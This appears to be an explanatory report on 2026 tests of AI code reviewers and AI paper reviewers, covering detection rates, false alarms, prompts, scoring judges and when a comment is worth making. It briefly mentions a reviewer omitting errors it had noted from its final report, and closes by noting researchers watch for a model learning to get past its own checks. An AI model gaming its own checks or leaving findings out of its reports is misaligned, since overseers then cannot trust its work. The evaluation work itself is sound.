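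The AI agents were less likely to find bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of file. They also missed more when the change was meant to fix another bug, perhaps because they concentrated on whether the fix worked. Usability bugs were harder for them to find than bugs in what the program does. Human reviewers were better than the agents at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs.

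When AI agents miss a bug, they have usually opened the file that contains it. In tests of six leading models, agents opened the faulty file in 96% of runs and commented on it in 80%, but identified the bug in 56%.

One reason is that they rely heavily on reading. Only 8% of their steps involved running code. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, all the models approved a faulty condition because they relied on a code comment and the author's description of what it was supposed to do. Opus 5 found a bug in the video downloader yt-dlp that other models missed. It fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the relevant code and found that the code worked on only two of the nine livestream pages tested.

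#### Results on private code

The researchers also built 800 tasks from two private code collections at a large company. Detection was as much as 25.5% lower than on the public projects. Only 23% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the public projects. This difference explains about a fifth of the drop in detection.

The rest is harder to explain. The private code may be harder to review because the collections average over 100,000 files, against about 3,000 for the public projects, and a reviewer needs to know a good deal about the company's own systems. Another possibility is that the models saw some of the public projects, and even the later fixes, during training, whereas they cannot have seen the private code.

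#### What does more effort buy?

Some ways of spending more computing power on a review are much better value than others. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, from its lowest to its highest setting increased detection from about 36% to 57%, but made the reviews 23 times as expensive.

Asking for a more comprehensive review gave the most improvement for the money. It added almost six percentage points for Opus 4.8 and raised the cost by 10%. It didn't improve Opus 5's first five comments, probably because Opus 5 already writes long reviews. Running GPT-5.6 Sol five times and merging the results added less than five points and cost more than five times as much.

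Yang and colleagues conclude that agents can review small, low-stakes changes unsupervised, but that a person should have the final say on anything important.

### Why do similar tests give lower scores?

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, November 2026) reports much lower figures. It tested four models, each with two ways of running a review, on changes that had introduced 174 known defects. The best combinations of model and review method found about a third of the defects.

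The models in this test are older than the publication date suggests. The two best were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini found 34% of the defects in CR-Bench and 33% of the CRBugBench bugs that were discovered only after merging. CR-Bench's defects also come from problems reported after merging, so the two benchmarks may be about equally hard for the same model. But the agents and scoring rules differ, so the close match may be partly luck.

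Google's Gemini Code Assist, the ready-made product in the test, found only 8.1% of the known defects, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by the quality of its comments would not know how many defects it missed. Pereira and colleagues therefore recommend that teams test a reviewer on known defects before adopting it.

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, March 2026) reports a still lower range. Eight leading models, shown only the changed lines from 350 code changes, found 15% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Those issues may include matters of taste, which an AI critic can hardly be expected to guess. Without the rest of the project, the models also could not check how the changed code would be used.

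### Security flaws in widely used software

Programmers often overlook security flaws unless they are told to look for them. AI critics now find more than half of such flaws, even in very large programs. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind CRBugBench, tested AI critics in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* They collected 265 real security flaws from nine projects, including the Firefox browser and OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. They then gave eight agents the changes that had introduced the flaws and asked for a security review.

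| Model | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% |

The top four are too close to rank. Models have improved quickly here too. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found.

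An agent got credit only if it explained what caused the flaw, so a vague warning about the right line did not count. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong diagnosis. For example, one change to curl, a common tool for transferring data, left the program pointing to memory that it would later free. All eight agents reported something in that file, but four described a memory leak and the three GPT models described a logic error.

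The detection rate counts these as complete misses, but a developer who investigates a wrong diagnosis may find the real flaw. The developer may instead fix the problem the agent described, or dismiss the report as a false alarm, and leave the real flaw in place.

All eight agents missed the same 23 of the 265 flaws. If their misses were independent, we would expect fewer than one shared miss. AI critics from different companies evidently find the same flaws difficult, much as human reviewers do. Most of these 23 flaws were logic errors.

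Software that companies provide for security reviews does not always help. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because the model more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code software raised Opus 5.5's rate by 7.7 points, at about ten times the cost.

### Planted bugs and clean copies in 2026

One of the highest detection rates of 2026 comes from *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou planted 65 defects in software for analyzing X-ray telescope data, including made-up values, a reversed sign on an angle, and tests that could never fail. Automatic checks stopped 18 of the defects, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the other 47 in November 2026 or shortly before. It rejected 46 of them, and in 44 of those cases it identified the planted defect in its explanation.

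GPT-5.6 Sol also rejected 40 of 69 changes without planted errors, so its 98% detection rate is less impressive than it looks. Most of its objections to those changes were about real weaknesses, usually incomplete tests, so many of the rejections were not strictly false alarms.

Seven other models reviewed the same material. Each of the eight caught between 31 and 46 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 clean changes. The three GPT models caught the most defects and also rejected the most clean changes. Zhou chose the strictest reviewer because a wrong rejection only leads to another round of review, whereas a missed defect would end up in the software.

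The test may also have been easier than average for AI critics. Eleven of the planted errors were based on objections that this system's AI reviewer had raised in earlier work, so Zhou already knew that a model could spot errors of that kind.

Companies that sell AI code reviewers also run planted-bug tests. According to Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks*, the company planted 580 issues in 100 real code changes and had people check them. DeepSource objects in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* that a model wrote the bugs, a model judged the results, and Qodo did not publish the answer key. DeepSource sells a competing product, but its last objection is serious because nobody outside Qodo can repeat the scoring.

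Qodo reported a score of 60.1% for its own product. This is an *F1 score*, which combines precision and detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

An F1 of 60% could mean that precision and the detection rate are both 60%, or that precision is 90% and the detection rate only 45%, and a buyer would want to know which. Qodo itself acknowledges that most benchmarks in this field come from vendors and that the vendor's own product often wins.

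### Is this code correct?

In some tests, the critic gives a verdict instead of a list of comments. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. One design in each pair was correct and the other had a bug, usually a natural error by a code-writing model. The critics saw one design at a time.

Eleven of the 12 models missed no more than 3.5% of the buggy designs, but how often they rejected correct designs varied widely. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of the correct designs, while GPT-4.1, a much older model, rejected 58.8%. GPT-4.1 missed fewer bugs than Haiku, so anyone who compared only detection rates would choose the worse reviewer.

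A model can also correctly call a design buggy for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the buggy designs buggy, but correctly explained the defect in only 41%. Together, all 12 models identified the real defect in 94% of their correct "buggy" verdicts.

GPT-4.1 got 86% of its verdicts right when it had to work through the design first, compared with 70% when it stated the verdict first. Taking the majority verdict from five runs did not help, because the model nearly always gave the same answer.

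The results were much worse in another test from November 2026. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models whether finished software written by coding agents was correct. The models were right 53% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss.

Models do well on chip designs but badly here, most likely because the coding agents had already removed the easy errors. Agents test their work before they hand it in, so the remaining errors are mostly ones that their tests missed. The code is also harder to judge than a self-contained chip design with a specification, because it belongs to real projects that an agent has been changing one request after another. A critic that reads an agent's finished work therefore faces harder errors than a tester would usually plant.

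### Searching a whole project

In most of these tests, the critic is told which piece of code to examine. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 projects as they stood at the start of 2025, without telling them where to look. Maintainers fixed 2,457 bugs in these projects over the next 18 months, and the study counted how many of them the agents could find.

An agent that was given a whole project and asked to audit it found less than 1% of these bugs, because it reported only a handful of problems and stopped. The researchers then split each project into small groups of files and started a separate review for each group, which raised the detection rate roughly tenfold. GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort did best, finding 20.8% of the bugs. Its reviews reported 8,285 problems in total and cost $1,185.

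More effort helped mainly because the critics reported more suspected bugs. GPT-5.6 Luna's detection rate rose from 5.3% to 17.3% as its cost rose from $8 to $131, while the share of its reports that matched a known bug stayed at about 7%.

A panel of models examined a sample of the agents' reports that matched none of the 2,457 bugs and judged 84% of them to describe real problems. Paina and colleagues found that agents tended to report different kinds of problems from those maintainers fixed. Local slips, such as wrong arithmetic or a wrong comparison, made up 19% of the agents' reports but only 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Failures to handle some kind of input the code was supposed to accept made up 8% of the reports and 18% of the fixes.

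## How many planted errors do AI reviewers find in scientific papers?

In tests published in 2026, the best AI reviewers found between 64% and 81% of the errors planted in scientific papers. The BMJ's reviewers found about 30% of the major errors planted in the papers they were given, but those papers and errors were different. How many errors an AI reviewer finds also depends heavily on the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11% of the errors in one set of papers when the prompt only asked for a referee report, and 51% when it explained in detail what to check.

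### Where AI reviewers stood in 2025

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models on 713 altered copies of machine learning papers, each with one planted error. A model planted each error by listing the paper's main claims and rewriting a passage so that one claim no longer held. Each reviewing model read the altered paper and could name up to ten suspicious passages, in order of importance.

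GPT-5 did best. Its ten flagged passages included the planted error in 39.1% of the papers, and its first three included it in 19.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found about a fifth of the errors with ten passages.

These errors were unusually hard to find. Xi and colleagues had each model check the errors it had planted, and threw out any that it judged too easy or could find again. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors survived these checks, compared with 39% of Gemini's. The 39.1% detection rate is therefore for errors that a leading model of the time had already missed, so we can't compare it directly with the rates from 2026.

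Dycke and Gurevych (2025) planted logical errors in papers, asked models for ordinary reviews, and reported the result in their title, *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. According to Xi and colleagues, the study measured whether the reviews then focused more on the paper's soundness, not how many errors they caught. *ProReviewer* (2026) counted the errors caught in 115 of the same altered papers. Three AI review systems running on Qwen3.5-397B, a large model with downloadable weights, found 15% to 21% of them. *ProReviewer*'s own system found 27% with a much smaller model. It had recorded some of the errors it missed in its working notes but left them out of the review.

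### A conference tries it on 22,977 papers

In the autumn of 2025, the AAAI conference, one of the largest in AI research, gave every paper that reached full review an AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which ran on GPT-5 and cost less than a dollar per paper. It went through each paper in five stages, one for each topic in the table below. GPT-5 could run code in two of the stages and search the web in another. The system then wrote a review, checked it against the paper and revised it.

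To test the system, the researchers had GPT-5.4 plant 783 errors in copies of papers from the previous year's conference, with one error per copy. The table compares the full system with a single prompt asking for a review.

| What the planted error affected | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story (the problem, the main contribution and the support for it) | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
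| Evaluations (comparisons, data and statistics) | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness (equations, proofs and algorithms) | 61% | 76% |
| Significance (how the work relates to earlier research) | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

GPT-5 found 39% of the planted errors in one test and 64% in another. The results differed mostly because the tests used different errors and review systems. Some of the progress people attribute to newer models may come from better ways of using them.

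The stage that looked for significance errors caught 82 of the 154, but the final review mentioned only 69. GPT-5 therefore left out at least 13 when it condensed its findings. Greenhalgh raised the possibility that human reviewers also notice more than they write down, but with an AI system, researchers can check by reading the notes.

One weakness of this test is that GPT-5's training data runs to September 2024, and some of the original papers may have been online by then.

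### One prompt, three models

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine learning papers. They gave three models the same prompts, which helps separate the effect of the model from that of the instructions.

The shortest prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report. A 471-word prompt named the four kinds of error to look for (in citations, numbers, mathematics and general consistency) and gave a brief example of each. The longest prompt was almost 6,000 words long. The table shows the share of errors that each model found. Its last rows are for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7 and could also run programs and download papers.

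| Reviewer | Papers | One sentence | 471 words | About 6,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Astrophysics | 61% | 69% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Astrophysics | 37% | 53% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Astrophysics | 12% | 21% | 37% |
| Claude Code | Astrophysics | 29% | 53% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | Machine learning | 64% | 76% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Machine learning | 44% | 66% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Machine learning | 11% | 49% | 51% |
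| Claude Code | Machine learning | 34% | 67% | 73% |

With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found about 50 percentage points more of the planted errors than Gemini 3.1 Pro in both fields, mainly because Gemini missed nearly all the errors in numbers and mathematics. Better instructions helped the weaker models most, and most of the benefit came from naming the kinds of error. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 did worse with the long prompt than with the 471-word one.

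Human reviewers respond similarly. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, developers found far more security flaws when they knew to look for them, but also giving them a detailed checklist did not help them find more.

Small differences between scores in the table mean little. Each field had only 15 papers, so most of the rates have a margin of error of five to nine points.

With the simplest set-up in each test, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the planted errors in Nguyen and colleagues' test and 66% in Litvak's. About 60% therefore seems a reasonable rough figure for the share this model found in mid-2026 without special preparation.

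### Running code and fetching the cited papers

Tools helped only when the prompt got the model to use them. With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code wrote no programs and found fewer errors than the same model without tools. With the long prompt, it wrote 21 programs during the astrophysics reviews and found 91% of the errors in numbers, compared with 79% for the same model without tools. Its detection rate for errors in mathematics rose by 16 percentage points. On the machine learning papers, which had fewer equations and numbers to check, tools made no significant difference.

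Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers to see whether they supported the claims, but it never did. Zubeldia and colleagues built their own reviewer, Skepthical, which must do this. It picks out the most important claims that rest on other papers, downloads those papers and uses a model to compare the claims with them. It also checks equations with algebra software and numbers with short programs, and it combines models from three companies.

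On the astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 47% of the citation errors, while every other reviewer found less than 30%. Most of the citation errors that its citation check missed were in claims it had not selected for checking. On the machine learning papers, Skepthical found 53% of the citation errors, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each found 58% without opening any of the cited papers.

Zubeldia and colleagues suggest two explanations. First, anybody who knows the field could reject 14 of the 45 citation errors in the machine learning papers, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, compared with four of 45 in astrophysics. Second, the models probably know the machine learning literature better, since they also did better on the other citation errors in that field. Fetching papers therefore helps most in fields that a model knows less well.

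Skepthical found 71% of all planted errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning. That was less than two percentage points more than GPT-5.5 found with the 471-word prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. Skepthical took about 24 minutes and cost $2.41 per paper, while a single model with the long prompt took about two minutes and cost an average of 55 cents.

### Do errors distract from one another?

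AI reviewers don't seem to stop reading when they find a fatal flaw, as human reviewers may, at least when a paper contains four errors. Zubeldia and colleagues found that AI reviewers caught 47% of errors when the worst of the other three in the same copy was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. The five-point drop from clear to blatant has a confidence interval from about −12 to +1, so a moderate effect is still possible.

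Finding one error in a paper did not make an AI reviewer noticeably more or less likely to find the next one. This is consistent with AI reviewers working through the whole paper regardless of what they find.

The number of errors might still matter. Nguyen and colleagues planted a median of 46 per paper, so a reviewer that writes 20 comments can't catch them all unless some comments cover several errors.

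### Which errors do AI reviewers miss?

AI reviewers struggle to find errors that require knowledge from outside the paper, as the BMJ's reviewers did. In the AAAI test, the detection rate was lowest for errors about how the work relates to earlier research. In the astrophysics papers, the AI reviewers found an average of only 9% of the subtle citation errors and 24% of the blatant ones.

Long papers cause a different problem, because an error may contradict something written many pages earlier. The reading program that Nguyen and colleagues tested, which keeps a running summary, helps with such errors. It raised GPT-5.5's detection rate from 67% to 85% for errors in experimental design and analysis, and from 67% to 83% for false claims. It made almost no difference for small changes to formulas, such as a flipped sign or a wrong index (46% without the program and 47% with it), because a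 running summary can't help much with an error that is visible in a single equation.

These formula results are worse than those of Zubeldia and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.5 caught 74% to 91% of the errors in mathematics. Nguyen and colleagues ran the model without extra reasoning, which probably matters for algebra. Also, of ten of their planted formula errors checked by hand, two were not clearly valid errors.

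Detection also varied by field. GPT-5.5 with the reading program found 92% of the errors in econometrics papers but only 46% of those in papers on computational complexity, a theoretical branch of computer science. Each field had only three papers, so one unusually difficult paper could account for much of the difference.

#### Seven omissions that every system missed

In Litvak's test on psychology papers, eleven AI reviewers each found between 30 and 71 of the 100 planted errors. Some of the reviewers were the same model with different settings. GPT-5.5 found the most errors and Reviewer3, a commercial review service, found the fewest. Both were tested in June 2026.

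Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.8, also run in June, found 52 errors, while Opus 4.6 had found 59 in March. Opus 4.8 wrote about a quarter fewer comments. With only 100 errors, a gap of seven could be due to chance.

Seven of the 100 errors were missed by all eleven systems, and all seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the authors' statements about whether they registered the study in advance and whether they reported every measure they had taken. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked, so a careful reviewer would ask about the missing statements.

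Litvak gives no separate detection rate for omissions, so we don't know how many of the others the systems caught. But the result fits AbsenceBench, an earlier test Litvak cites, in which models were bad at spotting text deleted from a document even when they could compare it with the original.

Reviewers might find more errors if they had a list of what a paper should contain, since a specification seems to have helped code readers and Chauvin and colleagues' form seems to have helped beginners.

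#### What pooling adds

The general-purpose models in Litvak's test together found 91 of the 100 errors, 20 more than the best system alone. Adding the two commercial services brought the total to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. Nguyen and colleagues saw a smaller gain from pooling results. Six models using the same reading program together found 83% of the errors, while the best of them alone found 72%.

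Both results are much worse than reviewers would achieve if they missed errors independently. In that case, there would have been less than a 2% chance that all eleven of Litvak's systems missed the same error.

Systems that work differently can miss very different errors. Skepthical was the best reviewer at finding citation errors in the astrophysics papers, and Claude Code with the long prompt was the best at finding errors in numbers. For both types of error, the two systems' catches overlapped hardly more than they would by chance.

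In Litvak's test, Refine.ink found more of the errors that GPT-5.5 missed than any other service did, and it found 57 errors in total. It was strong on study design and statistics but weak on causal reasoning and missing information. It cost about $50 per paper, or $8.77 per error found, compared with about four cents per error for GPT-5.5.

### False alarms on clean copies

Zubeldia and colleagues also had the AI reviewers read the 30 papers without planted errors. A model picked out only the definite complaints from each review. Judges then decided whether each complaint was real, clearly false or ambiguous.

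On the astrophysics papers, less than 9% of the leading models' complaints were clearly false with the one-sentence or the long prompt. With the 471-word prompt, the share rose to 17% to 27%. For GPT-5.5, that prompt gave the highest detection rate in astrophysics (69%), but 17% of its complaints were false. With the long prompt, its detection rate fell to 61% and its share of false complaints to 3%. On the machine learning papers, the two longer prompts produced similar shares of false complaints, from 11% to 23% for the three models without tools.

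A reviewer can have a low share of false complaints without checking carefully. In astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 with the one-sentence prompt had the lowest share, 1%, but it made almost no complaints about mathematics or numbers.

Complaints about mathematics were by far the least reliable. Among those made by the leading systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general complaints. Mathematical complaints made up half of all false alarms.

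For these mathematics figures, Zubeldia and colleagues checked the complaints with Skepthical's own mathematics module. If the module misreads an equation, it may count a valid complaint as false. Using it also gives Skepthical an advantage, because the module has already screened many of Skepthical's complaints. This may partly explain Skepthical's low shares of false complaints, 3% in astrophysics and 4% in machine learning.

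Biswas and colleagues did not test clean copies, but they checked for invented references, a well-known weakness of AI models. In a sample of 100 AAAI reviews with 1,356 citations, they found only one mistake, a real paper credited to the wrong venue. The authors and reviewers they surveyed rated the AI reviews as more likely than human ones to contain technical errors and dwell on minor issues.

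### Why do some AI reviewers find so little?

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, reports that AI reviewers had a detection rate of only 12.1% on 145 errors planted in 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Most of the errors contradicted something else in the paper, such as a figure in the abstract that did not match the results, so a reviewer could catch them without outside knowledge.

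The two reviewers in this test were Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, open-weight models much older than those in the other 2026 tests. The version of Pixtral-Large used dates from November 2024. The prompt also asked for a general review with a score, strengths and weaknesses. When Alharbi added an instruction to check the abstract against the results and the text against the figures, detection rose to 22.2%.

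Both the models and the prompt probably contributed to the low score. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much newer model, also found only 11% to 12% of Zubeldia and colleagues' errors when the prompt asked only for a referee report. GPT-5.5 found over 60% with the same prompt, so a general request doesn't prevent every model from finding most of the errors. Nobody has reported how a newer model does on Alharbi's errors, so we can't say how much the models and the prompt each contributed.

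The old models also gave about the same scores to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected and papers those reviewers had clearly accepted. Seeing the figures made the models less likely to find errors, and half of the reviews written without the figures described them anyway.

Small models trained to review papers did even worse. Zubeldia and colleagues tested OpenReviewer-8B, a model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, and it found less than 2% of the errors in either field. Training on human reviews may teach a model to write like a reviewer without teaching it to find errors. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested the detector from PaperAudit-Bench, a 2026 benchmark of planted errors in machine learning papers. The detector found 2.3% of the errors in astrophysics and 2.8% in machine learning.

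### Can we trust the models that keep score?

All these tests used a model to judge whether a reviewer's comments matched the answer key, but some had stricter rules than others. Nguyen and colleagues first checked whether the comment quoted the altered passage. If it did, they asked Gemini 3 Flash to rate from 1 to 5 how well the explanation matched the planted error, and they accepted ratings of 3 or higher. A reviewer who noticed a contradiction but quoted only its unaltered side would therefore get no credit. Alharbi's judge required the comment to identify both where the error was and what was wrong.

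Human checks of the matching have mostly been small:

- Xi and colleagues had two people label 285 decisions. The two disagreed on 11% of them. On the other 253, the automatic method credited about 68 catches and the people 63.
- In Zubeldia and colleagues' check of a single paper, the panel of models credited slightly more catches than the person did.
- Alharbi rechecked 63 decisions and agreed with 92% of them. The judge was Pixtral-Large, which was also one of the two reviewers.
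- Litvak spot-checked a few cases and would have liked to check more.

We can see the direction of the mistakes only in the first two studies, where the models counted slightly too many errors as found. The published detection rates may therefore be slightly too high, but not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

A judge might also favour reviews written by a model from the same company. Zubeldia and colleagues compared each judge with the other two on the same reviews and found no sign of this. The choice of judges can still affect a score. When the researchers dropped the Google judge and counted every tie as a miss, Skepthical's detection rate in astrophysics fell from 71% to 63%.

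Mistakes in the answer key, by contrast, make reviewers look worse than they are. A member of Nguyen's team checked 40 planted errors by hand and found that 33 were valid, five were ambiguous and two were not errors.

### Results for newer models

The AI reviewers in these tests used models from June 2026 or earlier. Later models did much better in the code tests, so detection rates for papers have probably risen too.

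In October 2026, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, on a related task in *Tampered ML*. They took experiment plans from published machine learning papers and made a second version of each with a flaw in its method. This typically changed only 2% of the text. Each model saw both versions and had to choose the sounder one.

Each model judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and got credit only if it was right both times. Guessing would score 25%. Opus 5 scored 77.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 43%. Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest.

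These scores aren't detection rates, because a model that sees both versions doesn't have to find the suspicious passage, which makes the task easier than reviewing a paper. But the researchers made the test harder by removing the pairs that some models found easy. They also estimate that only 86% of the pairs are valid, so even a perfect judge might not score 100%.

Many of the mistakes came from how the models weighed a flaw rather than from failing to see it. When a model picked the sound plan in only one of the two orders, its explanation for that choice usually named the planted flaw. Models also tended to prefer a flawed plan if it gave more detail or followed common practice. One model noticed that a plan's image captions would leak information into the experiment, but preferred the plan because it disclosed the leak.

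## How many false alarms is a caught error worth?

The number of false alarms worth accepting for each caught error depends on how long a reported problem takes to check, how common serious errors are, and how much harm a missed one does. An author with one paper to fix can tolerate a long list of doubtful complaints, but a programmer who gets such a list with every change will probably stop reading. Most of the evidence comes from code review, where AI critics already comment on real work every day.

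### Why longer reviews catch more and invent more

Some of a critic's comments are more likely to be right than others. For example, a critic might find twenty possible problems in a program, with the chance that each is real falling from 95% for the first to 5% for the last. If it reports only the first three, they will probably all be real, but it will leave out real problems further down the list. Each extra comment may catch another error, but is more likely to be a false alarm than the one before it.

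Instructions can move the cut-off for reporting a bug. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues tested instructions ranging from reporting only critical and certain bugs to sharing as many findings as possible (*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, 2025). Stricter instructions gave higher precision but a lower detection rate. Adjusting the length bonus in CriticGPT's search has much the same effect.

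Critics also differ in how many errors they catch and how many false alarms they raise. In Kumar's test, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek found more issues than Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o, but also invented more. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports that its review tool of the same name found 12% to 20% of known issues with a precision of 25% to 38%. Claude Code found 23% to 29% with two of the models tested, but its precision was only 7% to 8%, or about 12 unmatched comments for every match, though some of the unmatched comments may not have been false alarms.

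The best critic therefore depends on what a team wants. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CodeReviewBench*, ranked 15 AI review tools by what developers on GitHub did with their comments in March and April 2026. CodeRabbit had the highest detection rate, 49.9%, but was not among the top five for precision. Greptile came second for precision, with 72.6%, but was not among the top five for detection. Skill matters as well, since Cubic came first for precision and third for detection. (One of the researchers works for Greptile and another for Augment, which also makes one of the tools.)

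### When is a comment worth making?

Trębacz and colleagues work at OpenAI, and in December 2025 they published the rule behind the company's own code reviewer. The expected value of a comment is:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × harm of a false alarm

A comment is worth making if this is above zero. Somebody has to check the comment whether or not it is right, so the cost of checking counts in full. The harm of a false alarm comes on top of that, for instance when a developer "repairs" code that was fine. Rearranging the rule shows how likely a comment has to be right:

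P(correct) > (cost of checking + harm of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + harm of a false alarm)

Suppose that checking a comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm does another five minutes of harm. If the bug would waste five hours later, the comment is worth making when its chance of being right is above 15 ÷ 305, or about 5%. If the bug would waste only 20 minutes, the threshold is 15 ÷ 25, or 60%. If it would waste less than the ten minutes of checking, the comment is not worth making even when it is certainly right. Many nitpicks fall into this last group, such as Trębacz and colleagues' example of a typo in a comment in somebody's personal research notebook.

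A critic should therefore report a possible security hole on much weaker evidence than a clumsy variable name. The right cut-off for reporting also differs between projects, so OpenAI lets users adjust it with written instructions. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 55% of developers had used instructions specific to a project or team to make AI reviews more precise.

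The harm from false alarms and missed errors is hard to estimate. In a talk with the same title as the OpenAI post, Trębacz described comments that looked wrong until an hour of close study showed they were right.

### Two critics and 1,000 changes

Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes to its code, and 50 of them contain a serious bug. The team can choose between two invented critics:

- Critic A catches 80% of the bugs and wrongly flags 20% of the clean changes. It reports 40 real bugs and raises 190 false alarms.
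- Critic B catches 50% of the bugs and wrongly flags 2% of the clean changes. It reports 25 real bugs and raises 19 false alarms.

At ten minutes per flag, A's 230 flags take about 38 hours to check and B's 44 take about seven. A takes 31 more hours and catches 15 more bugs, or about two hours per extra bug. If a missed serious bug would take more than two hours of the team's time, A is the better choice.

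A's average checking time, 58 minutes per bug over all 40 bugs, is misleadingly low. The team could have had 25 bugs from B at 18 minutes each, so the relevant figure is the extra checking time for each of the other 15.

That price depends heavily on how common bugs are:

cost per extra bug = checking time × (1 + (extra false-alarm rate ÷ extra detection rate) × (clean changes ÷ buggy changes))

With 50 buggy changes, this is 10 × (1 + (0.18 ÷ 0.30) × (950 ÷ 50)), or 124 minutes. The table shows the results for higher and lower bug rates.

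| Buggy changes per 1,000 | A: real bugs and false alarms | B: real bugs and false alarms | Extra checking with A | Cost per extra bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 and 160 | 100 and 16 | 34 hours | 34 minutes |
| 50 | 40 and 190 | 25 and 19 | 31 hours | 2 hours |
| 5 | 4 and 199 | 2.5 and 20 | 30 hours | 20 hours |

The extra checking time hardly changes from row to row, but in the last row it yields only one or two more bugs. If a missed bug wastes a working day, A is worth it in the first two rows but not in the third. If a missed bug could waste several weeks, as a security hole might, A is worth it in all three. If checking a flag took an hour instead of ten minutes, every figure in the last column would be six times as high.

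### The reviewer OpenAI deployed

OpenAI's choice was closer to critic B. Trębacz and colleagues accepted a modestly lower detection rate in exchange for comments developers could trust, because people bypass a safety system that is slow or noisy. They trained the reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, two coding models from 2025.

OpenAI's reviewer can search all of a project's files and run code. Experienced engineers rated comments on recent changes to open-source projects, and GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had these abilities. Training it specifically for review improved the results further. Kumar, however, found that adding the contents of files made every model worse. One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI's reviewer can choose which files to open, while a model given extra text in its prompt has to sort through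 all of it.

By October 2025, the system was reviewing more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Inside the company, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

This share isn't quite the same as precision, because a developer can ignore a correct comment or follow a wrong one. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 AI comments on public Python projects and found that developers had marked a similar share of Codex's comments, 54.8%, as resolved. The researchers also read 470 discussions of comments that developers had not marked as resolved. In 67, the developer said the comment was wrong, and in 112 the code was intentional. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment after all. These discussions may not be typical, since 93% of the comments not marked as resolved got no reply.

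A critic can also have a high share of its comments resolved because it raises mostly easy issues. Developers resolved 72.9% of the comments by GitHub's Copilot, but only 18% of those concerned functional defects, compared with 89% for Codex. A critic can raise its precision by withholding doubtful comments, so *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) argues that a precision figure means little unless we also know how many of the withheld comments were right.

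#### Less thinking, more missed bugs

The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Of these comments, 46% led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes.

Trębacz and colleagues also varied how much thinking the reviewer could do. They tested it on bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so the test leaves out bugs that reviewer missed. Even with little thinking, GPT-5.1-Codex found a large share of them. But it found fewer in AI-written code than in human-written code, and its detection rate fell faster on AI-written code as the researchers reduced its thinking. The researchers suggest AI-written code may be harder to verify. Because the same model writes and reviews the code, they also watch for signs of it learning to get past its own checks.

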